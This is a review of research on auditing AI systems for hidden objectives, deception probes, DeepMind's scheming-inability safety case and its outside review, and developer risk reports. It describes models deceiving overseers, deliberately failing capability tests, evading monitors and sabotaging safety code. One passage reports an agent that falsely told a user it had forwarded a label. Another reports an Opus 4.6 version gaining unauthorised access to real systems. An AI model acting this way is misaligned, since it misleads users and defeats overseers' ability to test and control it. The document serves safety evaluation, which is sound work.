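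The game shows that auditors can find a concealed objective, at least when one exists. It is weaker evidence about which kind of access they need, because the only team with restricted access lacked both the weights and the training data. Auditors can sometimes find an objective just by reading the training data, so the result doesn't establish that looking inside the model made the difference. Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as support for internal evidence, but it supports their case less clearly than they suggest.

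Human teams can't repeat the same auditing game, because they know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models for an AI agent to audit. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with invented documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

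The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most versions, use one other tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus a second model that writes varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
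| Chat plus summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last tool made things worse because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Success depended as much on how the researchers had trained the model as on the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve additional tools than with chat alone.

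These rates give a rough idea of how much evidence an audit provides when it finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers that probability to about 4.5% if the auditor would detect such a behaviour 58% of the time, but only to about 8% if the auditor would detect it 22.2% of the time.

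Even this overstates how well the agent would do in practice. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure false alarms on clean models. The agent always made ten guesses, and a judge who knew the answer picked out the right one. In a real audit, someone would have to investigate all ten and might find that none was right.

A stronger agent would probably do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, which sometimes had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Even so, the large differences between groups of models make it hard to choose a single detection rate for an assurance case, because nobody knows which group a naturally occurring hidden objective would most resemble.

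### What a linear probe measures

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These are its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h values are the activations, the w values are the weights and b is a constant. To build a lie detector, researchers collect activations from answers they have labelled honest or deceptive, then choose the weights that best separate the two groups, usually with logistic regression. To judge a new answer, they can average the scores of its tokens and flag the answer if the average is above a threshold. They often set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary honest answers.

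AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The best-known results come from Apollo Research, which built deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B in 2025. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression worked best of the several types tried. The tests used situations unlike the training examples, such as a model concealing insider trading. Seth and Sankarapu report that the probe had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%.

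Those catch rates are probably too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?*. They could reproduce the published performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method classifies a whole answer by its average score, but the code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. When they corrected this, the catch rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

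A probe that catches 73.2% of lies could still be useful, depending on how common lies are. If 1 in 1,000 answers is a lie, then in 100,000 answers the probe would catch about 73 of the 100 lies and also flag 999 honest answers, or 1% of them. Only about one flag in 15 would be correct. That may be accurate enough for choosing which conversations a person should read, but not for accusing a model of lying.

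A probe can also have a high AUROC but catch few lies at a usable threshold, because AUROC summarises performance at every threshold, including those that flag too many honest answers to use. Suppose 2% of honest answers score higher than every lie, and the rest score lower than every lie. The AUROC is 0.98, but at a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers, the probe catches no lies.

A probe can use the activations of a model other than the one that wrote the answer. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts from other models. Such probes show what can be detected from a transcript, but they are not direct evidence about the internals of the model that wrote it.

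### Lies the probe has not seen

An auditor looking for an unknown objective can't train a probe on examples of it, so it matters whether a probe works on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on four language models that were told to lie about simple facts. With full access and plenty of data, the detectors' AUROC averaged 0.99 on lies of that kind and 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, where a model picks a different answer because the user seems to have harmful intentions, the detectors for two of the models performed at about chance.

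Giving Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors, which were small neural networks, access to more layers or training examples did not reliably improve them. The layer nearest the output added 0.13 to AUROC on familiar lies, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. On unfamiliar lies, more layers or examples sometimes made the detectors worse, probably because they learned details specific to the training lies.

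The same study found that access mattered much less for fairness. When auditors estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions, seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries could reduce it by 0.04 to 0.10. The models were small classifiers trained on artificial data, but the result makes sense because a fairness gap is defined by the model's outputs. It also fits Seth and Sankarapu's view that behavioural evidence is enough for claims about bias.

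von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked into what probes actually pick up. If honest answers in the training data also tend to follow instructions, a probe may learn to detect obedience instead of honesty. To check, the researchers asked questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told the model to answer in square brackets. They then compared a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]".

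One of Apollo Research's probes had an AUROC of 0.17 on this test, so it gave the false answer the higher honesty score in about 83% of comparisons. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of three such tests. The researchers also built a new probe whose training data included truthful answers that broke instructions. It passed all three tests, as expected, because they had designed it with those tests in mind, but it also did well on false statements by models playing characters such as a flat-earther. They expect that there are other misleading patterns not yet found.

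Sparse autoencoders are meant to work without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature has a recognisable meaning, so an auditor could notice a suspicious one without knowing in advance what to look for.

Sparse autoencoders have given disappointing results so far. In AuditBench, they were of little benefit on any group of models. They did help with one model that was biased against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in 8 of 16 audits with the tool and 1 of 16 without it, but two tools that only used prompts each raised the figure to 15. In another case, the features pointed to programming problems, where the planted behaviour occurred, but the agent still missed it. Seth and Sankarapu also cite studies in which sparse autoencoders did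 worse than linear probes, or even random baselines, on practical tasks.

### Whether planted lies are real lies

All of these experiments depend on the planted property resembling the one that developers worry about. Cooney and colleagues doubt that it does in many cases. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is some other colour. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might have learned to repeat it automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available test models and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said, so a lie detector that didn't flag their statements may have been right.

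The researchers therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One was trained to believe that its user was female. It chose feminine word endings when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

They compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models told to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so random guessing scores 0.5.

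| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research's type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| A classifier that uses answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers had selected the test cases because the reasoning revealed the belief, so this detector had an advantage that it might not have with a model that left the belief out of its reasoning.

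Training may not be the main reason the first probe failed. The probe also did badly on models that had received the same gender secret as an instruction, which suggests that it is poor at detecting this type of lie however the model came to tell it. Its AUROC on the trained models was still 0.75, so its scores carried some signal, but the threshold set on ordinary answers no longer worked.

To prove that a model is lying, researchers need some way to find out what it believes, which is already a kind of lie detection. More careful work may not remove this circularity. The experiments therefore leave out lies that nobody can detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has goal G". They think a more modest use, as one of several auditing tools, is still plausible.

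Sheshadri and colleagues argue that planted properties may be easier to find than natural ones, because training on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of a model in ways that researchers can often interpret. An objective that developed throughout training might be more spread out.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine models without planting any hidden ability or objective in them. They gave the models everyday tasks in simulated apps, put pressure on them in various ways, and compared what each model told the user with the log of its actions. In one task, a model had to forward a return label to a friend but couldn't read the attachment. One model reported the problem. Another, which scored higher for completing the task, created a text file with the original filename, sent it and told the user that it had forwarded the label.

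The log records what happened, so an auditor can catch this kind of deception without knowing what the model believes. However, the study used Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the nine models under test, to judge the transcripts. A log also can't show whether a model has a goal it hasn't yet acted on, and claims about hidden objectives are about such goals.

### A pilot with thresholds set in advance

Seth and Sankarapu propose to test whether internal evidence could work in an outside audit. The developer first makes a claim that a certain behaviour is reliable in a certain context, for example that the model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides ordinary test results, it supplies three kinds of evidence:

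| Evidence | What it should show | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | The model's activations reveal whether a prompt calls for the behaviour | AUROC of 0.95 on scenarios kept out of training |
| Activation patching | Disabling particular components of the model weakens the behaviour | An effect of 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate |
| Comparison before and after safety training | The pattern that the probe reads, or the components involved, emerged during safety training | Any positive change |

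An independent body sets these minimums before the audit, and the developer and verifier can agree to raise them but not lower them. The verifier repeats the analysis on secure hardware that keeps the model's weights sealed. The computing budget is also fixed beforehand, for example at one day on a single H100 AI chip. This stops the developer from continually increasing the computation required and the verifier from searching until it finds something. The verifier publishes the result even if the evidence fails.

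Setting thresholds in advance and publishing failures would improve on most of the practice described so far. But the 0.95 minimum is a weak point. Seth and Sankarapu based it on Apollo Research's AUROC results, and a probe can score above 0.95 while catching few lies at a usable false-positive rate. A minimum catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate, measured on kinds of deception the probe was not trained on, would be much harder to meet by accident.

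The example claim is also easier to check than the ones that motivated the proposal. A verifier can check refusals by sending prompts and reading the answers, and the pilot accepts only claims that someone can decide on a set of test cases like this. That excludes claims such as "the model has no hidden objective". A successful pilot would usefully show that outsiders can reproduce internal evidence about a known behaviour, but they would still need a way to use such evidence when they don't know what they are looking for.

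Computing requirements and limited access to models also constrain the pilot. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Full patching is not yet practical on secure hardware for models with 405 billion or more, so the verifier would lack part of the evidence for the largest models. The comparison before and after training also requires a version of the model that developers are reluctant to share.

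## A published inability case and its outside review

In a safety case published in May 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The case is part of *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a paper by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues. Almost a year later, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

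DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro would lack the skills to do severe harm even if it had a hidden objective. This inability claim is easier to test than the claim that the model has no hidden objective, which DeepMind did not try to establish.

### The logic of the case

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
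2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So it could not cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it runs in. DeepMind considered three threats: a model working inside the company might sabotage the company's code, research or decisions.

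The phrase "top human-level" comes from a comparison with employees. In DeepMind's view, ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. An AI under similar oversight would therefore have to be about as good at hiding as those people to cause the same harm.

The second premise has some redundancy, because the model has to lack only one of the two abilities. Suppose DeepMind were 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks awareness. If the two judgements were independent, DeepMind could be 96% sure that the model lacks at least one. But both judgements rest on the model failing tests, and a model that failed on purpose would make both wrong.

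The redundancy also disappears if either half of the first premise is false. If a model can cause severe harm without much stealth, a lack of stealth is no protection, and the whole case depends on the awareness tests. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to argue that the model lacks both abilities.

### What the tests found

DeepMind built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In each stealth test, the model has to achieve a devious goal without raising suspicion. In one of them, it works in customer support and can handle more requests by breaking company rules if an overseer doesn't catch it. Many of the awareness tests check whether the model notices that its own settings are stopping it from finishing a task and changes them.

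*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, gives results for a preview version that made 50 attempts at each test. It never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness tests. Its highest success rate on an awareness test was 42%, when it had to give itself access to more tools. It rarely succeeded on three of the five stealth tests. It succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time on the other two, which was similar to human performance.

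After 50 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level, and a model used daily inside a company would get far more than 50 chances. How much this matters depends on the ability. A failed attempt at stealth may alert an overseer, while a failed attempt to discover something about the setting may have no consequences for the model.

The two human-level stealth scores don't refute the case, because its premise is about the most skilled humans rather than typical ones. But they make the case depend heavily on the human baselines, which came from very few people and which DeepMind's researchers said to take "with a pinch of salt".

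Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below its threshold for concern. It reported that the model often did not reason through its situation or find a credible strategy, and sometimes struggled with long plans. This is some evidence that the failures were genuine, though a model that was hiding its abilities could also write down poor reasoning.

DeepMind's researchers identified many of the weaknesses in their own case. Several concern the comparison with employees. An AI may act too fast for its overseers, get many more opportunities to do harm than a person, or write code that reviewers can't follow. Companies may also watch AI agents less closely than staff, because agents produce so much work and oversight costs money.

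The researchers also had doubts about the tests. A model could fail tests that are too hard or too specific and still be dangerous. Better supporting software might raise the scores later, and the model might have recognised the tests or underperformed deliberately. DeepMind still expected the case to hold for the near future, and limited it to the model's immediate successors over four months.

### Six reviewers, one day a week

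The six members of the review team each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the main claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end. The team had much less contact with DeepMind than the research organisation METR had with Anthropic when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

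The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-designed. The review is therefore independent of DeepMind but not of the method it used.

Each team member first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, to avoid groupthink. Together, these first notes contained many of the objections the team later developed, and members with more experience in AI and safety assurance had found more of them. A few experienced people reading a case separately for a day or two might therefore provide a good part of the benefit of a full review.

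The team then checked the logic of every step, looked for other ways the model could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Two members each took one branch of the argument and criticised each other's work. Their final list has 20 defeaters, and the reviewers note that DeepMind had already identified ten of them.

DeepMind deserves credit for listing the doubts, but that doesn't resolve them. Assurance 2.0 lets a team accept a doubt as a residual risk if the team has assessed the risk and can justify accepting it. DeepMind did not estimate these risks or explain why they were acceptable. Because so many doubts were still open, the reviewers did not try to estimate an overall level of confidence.

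### Undefined harm, undefined system

The case does not define "severe harm". Another DeepMind paper describes it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers had to set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The first premise could be true or false depending on this definition. A model that wanted to take over a company would probably have to hide its intentions for a long time, while one that wanted to cause a billion dollars of damage might need to hide them only once.

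The reviewers also couldn't tell which system the case covered. A model deployed inside Google may have memory, tools, access to internal systems, and software that monitors it. The reviewers diagrammed such a system with eleven components and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model itself. This slightly understates what DeepMind tested, since the model also had software to help it plan and reflect. But the tests mostly covered single sessions, so they could not show what a model might learn about its setting over weeks of work.

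The term "internal deployment" was also unclear. It could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome.

The main claim in DeepMind's diagram is broader than the claim in the paper's text. The abstract describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. The diagram uses the stronger "could not" and leaves out scheming, so it also covers a misaligned model that does damage openly. The reviewers took the broader wording to be deliberate, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

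Some of these gaps may be in the publication and not in DeepMind's own analysis. The company may well have unpublished descriptions of its systems and studies of their hazards, which the reviewers acknowledge they would not have seen. The reviewers write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing it.

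### Whether severe harm needs stealth

DeepMind's comparison with employees depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labels its support for the claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that the claim is true. They then looked for counter-examples.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In each case, a single bad change got through the normal checks and caused the damage, without anyone needing to hide it.

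These examples are weaker than the reviewers suggest. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, so they show that a harmful change can get past ordinary checks, but not that someone could reliably get one past them on purpose. Companies make a huge number of changes, so one disastrous change is little evidence of how likely any particular attempt is to succeed.

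Accidents still count against the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram, because that claim isn't limited to covert harm and the premise about people under oversight doesn't exclude honest mistakes.

The review mentions a better counter-example only briefly. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders concealed huge unauthorised positions. This was deliberate deception by an insider, and the loss was far above the reviewers' threshold. It is hard to say whether the trader had "top human-level" stealth, because DeepMind doesn't define that either.

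The reviewers also argue that a model's surroundings could make up for missing abilities. Someone might put the relevant details about the company into the model's instructions, so it doesn't have to discover them. An employee might give an agent far more access than it needs. Or the model could take a series of steps that each look innocent to a monitor.

In another of the reviewers' scenarios, a misaligned model helps to maintain the company's safety software and quietly weakens it, and a more capable successor later exploits the weaknesses. The reviewers rate the scenario's plausibility as low to moderate but rising, and say it generally doesn't require stealth because people couldn't reliably check so much AI-written code. But getting harmful code past the people checking it is a way of getting around oversight, which is what DeepMind means by stealth. The scenario suggests that a model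 would need less stealth than DeepMind assumed, but it is weaker evidence that a model would need none.

For situational awareness, the case cites expert consensus and refers to two sources, both of which the reviewers read. One describes a model that deceives its overseers by reasoning about its own training. This supports the idea that deliberate scheming needs some awareness, but doesn't establish how much. The other also discusses failures that need no awareness, such as reward hacking. So the premise is plausible for scheming, but the sources don't establish that "basic" awareness is the minimum for severe harm.

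### From failed tests to a missing ability

The reviewers weighed the evidence for each claim in the way that Assurance 2.0 recommends, but gave their answers in words:

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming needs | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on these tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
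| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

So the evidence gives moderate support to claims about the tests and weak support to claims about what the model could do in real use.

The reviewers' most convincing point is that DeepMind's eleven awareness tests amount to about three distinct tests. Nine follow one pattern, in which the model has to realise that it can't finish the task without editing a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a tool and finding information in logs. A model might also fail all eleven because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation well.

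The reviewers think only two of the stealth tests provide meaningful support for DeepMind's claim, one on covering up evidence and one on evading a monitor. A third, on breaking rules over a long task, may measure planning as much as stealth. The model did about as well as people on the remaining two, and the reviewers count these results as weak evidence against the claim. They also doubt that these two tests measure stealth specifically. One tests whether the model can influence a person's decision, which may depend more on persuasion or on how rushed the person is than on stealth.

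The reviewers admit that their ratings are subjective. They avoided numbers because the tests overlap and any probabilities would have been guesses. The two members who did the weighing found that it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful".

The scale is also hard to interpret. The claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the awareness tests is close to a matter of record, yet it has the same rating as the much more debatable claim that the stealth tests reflect real scheming. The count of distinct tests is more useful than the ratings because anyone can check it against the published tests.

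The reviewers did not report running any tests, although DeepMind had released its tests publicly. Rerunning a few of them with better supporting software would have shown whether the low scores came from weak elicitation. The review identifies ways the results could be misleading but contains no new evidence that they are.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases. These are more modest than the kind Bloomfield and Rushby proposed, because they argue only that DeepMind hasn't justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro is dangerous.

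The first concerns the tests, and its strongest point is that a model with even modest awareness could be able to fail a test of awareness on purpose and have a reason to do so. Treating the scores as reliable therefore partly assumes what the case is meant to prove. DeepMind acknowledged that a model might fail deliberately but reported no measures to rule this out.

The same counter-case makes the more demanding argument that testing outputs alone can't establish the one-in-a-billion failure rates expected of other safety-critical systems. That is true, but it would rule out any purely behavioural case for an advanced model, however good the tests were. It supports requiring other kinds of evidence, but is little help in judging whether these tests were better or worse than they could have been.

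The second counter-case, about human oversight, may be the most damaging, because a model needs top human-level stealth only if its overseers are good at their job. DeepMind doesn't describe who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. People who supervise automated systems also tend to trust them too much, get tired of alerts and work under time pressure. In DeepMind's own tests, current models could sway human decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. If AI helps write the software that monitors AI, the oversight is also no longer independent of what it oversees.

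The third objection is that the case covers only the model, not the company. Developers update models often, so a result for one version may not apply to the next. The testing software might contain errors, or a model with access to it might tamper with it. Managers might weaken oversight under commercial pressure. Aviation and nuclear regulators would expect evidence about these risks, and much of it would have to come from process checks, which DeepMind's case doesn't include.

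The reviewers say that any one of the four problems in this last counter-case would undermine confidence in the case. That seems too strong, because a company with a mediocre safety culture can still measure a model correctly, and missing information about its governance should lower confidence by an amount that depends on how bad the governance is likely to be.

### Research paper or deployment case

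The reviewers judged DeepMind's inability case by the standard for a decision to deploy a model, but admit that they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision. They thought of more than a dozen possible purposes for the case, from supporting a deployment decision to encouraging further research. If the paper was exploratory, many of their complaints are about things it wasn't meant to provide.

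The timing partly supports this defence. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025). The case appeared in May, so the published version can't have informed the launch, although DeepMind may have done the work earlier. Google's safety framework of September 2025 also described its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

But Google did use the argument, and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case. After outside testers found that the model could scheme about as well as other models, the *Gemini 2.5* paper cited the model's limited situational awareness as evidence that the risk of severe harm was low.

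Google relied more on the argument in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro showed a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that this could affect users, but judged it very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model wasn't capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. In the report, Google calls the approach exploratory and says it has no explicit criteria for accepting risk under it.

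It is reasonable to hold an argument to a deployment standard once a company relies on it to judge that deceptive behaviour is tolerable. The reviewers say the gaps they found reflect the state of the field and aren't unique to DeepMind. They praise the company for publishing the argument and the tests, which made the review possible.

The review came out on 27 April 2026, long after the four months the case was meant to cover. Its objections were too late to affect any decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they are useful for later cases.

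### Later versions of the argument

Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. (Google reported four stealth tests this time instead of five.) In many cases the newer model scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it did much worse on one of the two stealth tests where the older model had roughly matched people. This could be due to chance, differences in training or deliberate underperformance, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

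Google's experts can also read the model's written reasoning. By Google's measures, 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts were comprehensible and 99.85% were informative about its output. Readable reasoning makes deliberate failure easier to spot, but the model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

A safety case relies more heavily on its inability argument if models become more inclined to scheme. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5 models. It attributes the sabotage it observed largely to models playing along with scenarios they recognised as fictional and pursuing goals too single-mindedly. The second tendency appeared to be stronger in more capable models.

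Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) changed the role of stealth and situational awareness. It came out ten days before the review, so it isn't a reply to the published version, but it addresses some of the same problems. It defines internal deployment as releases restricted to Google employees and singles out high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. If a model has enough of both abilities that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from those internal uses. The assessment can take into account how inclined the model is to misbehave as well as what it can do.

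The framework still sets no threshold for severe harm. It also classes this level of stealth and awareness as a risk of "significant but not severe" harm, although the 2025 case treated these two abilities as necessary for a model to cause severe harm. Google requires a full safety case only at higher levels, which it defines by how far AI can speed up or automate AI research. The framework treats the risk from a model below all its thresholds as acceptable because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to serious harm. This is also an inability argument, with the same weakness that tests may miss an ability.

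Google has since added protection that doesn't depend on inability. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind says it is deploying systems that monitor the model's reasoning and actions and stop it when necessary. An argument based on such systems would need evidence that the monitoring works against a model that may be trying to evade it. The reviewers found this kind of evidence about oversight missing in 2025.

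Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues later reused DeepMind's case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagined a robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. The company could use DeepMind's argument as a component of its own safety case, but would still have to justify the oversight at its own site. They conclude that customers would benefit from such component cases for the models they buy, and that frontier developers do not currently provide them.

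## Developers' risk reports and what happened afterwards

Few absence claims about released models come with an argument as detailed as DeepMind's. Most appear in system cards and evaluation reports, alongside test results. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined such reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies usually gave their results without explaining why they thought the results implied safety, especially for biological weapons and hacking.

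In its report on o3, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which meant they had not yet crossed its threshold for high risk. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy to be useful. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. These scores look more like evidence that o3 was dangerous than that it was below the threshold. OpenAI may have had a good reason to think otherwise, but it didn't give one or say what score would have changed its mind.

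Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks, while METR got 0.51 from the same model. The newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test, so the gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman calls these examples "cherry-picked", so they don't show how common the problem is. Outsiders can't find out because companies publish so little about their elicitation.

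### Whether newer system cards do better

The system cards of late 2026 are better in one respect, because developers admit to more in them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, which is a threshold that a reader can at least understand.

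OpenAI made a similar concession about hacking before releasing its Astra models, writing that it could not rule out that they had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. One way to reach that level is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. By November, OpenAI had concluded that both GPT-6.2 models had reached Critical. A developer that concedes that its model has an ability must show that its safeguards work, rather than that the ability is absent.

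Claims about hidden objectives have improved less. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic used interpretability tools to check whether the model believed its alignment tests were tests. In 43% of transcripts, the model's internals seemed to connect that belief to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how much worse the model might behave when it thinks a situation is real.

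### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic sets out most of its reasoning about misaligned behaviour in separate risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and concluded that the risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

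Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The report considered eight routes to catastrophe, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of future models. It also made four general claims, which METR assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026):

| Anthropic's claim | Evidence includes | METR's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
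| Its training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Experience with earlier models, scans of training tasks | Mostly agree |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Simulated scenarios, study of the model's internals, monitoring of use, outside tests | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Test scenarios that change with each run | Uncertain |
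| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's monitoring and security | Capability tests, a staff survey | Agree |

The second claim covers only what Anthropic found. Concluding from it that the model has no dangerous goals requires the third claim, the one METR would not endorse. METR expected the model to recognise artificial scenarios, and thought it could learn little from the results unless Anthropic also studied how that recognition affected behaviour. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. In its own tests, for example, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and the older Opus 4.5 in five, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

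METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five, and all of them changed their answers, so in the final results no one believed the model could do this. METR worried that the five had felt pressured. Even without pressure, following up only with people who gave worrying answers can correct overestimates of the model's abilities but not underestimates.

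METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, partly because of evidence from outside the report. The public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident without that evidence.

METR's review improved Anthropic's risk report. METR asked more than two dozen questions and saw the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. After Anthropic revised the text, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones.

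### The incident that nobody had noticed

In January 2026, before METR wrote that review, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's computer systems during a hacking test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the open internet.

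In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three other incidents of this kind. The search missed the January case, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The January case doesn't strictly contradict METR's point about weeks of public use, because it happened in a test. But a period with no known failures is good evidence only if someone would have noticed a failure, and Anthropic took about seven months to find this one.

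Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A search that catches each incident only half the time would find all four about 6% of the time, so the result is mildly reassuring about the search's reliability. However, it isn't a fair test, because Anthropic already knew about those four incidents when it designed the search.

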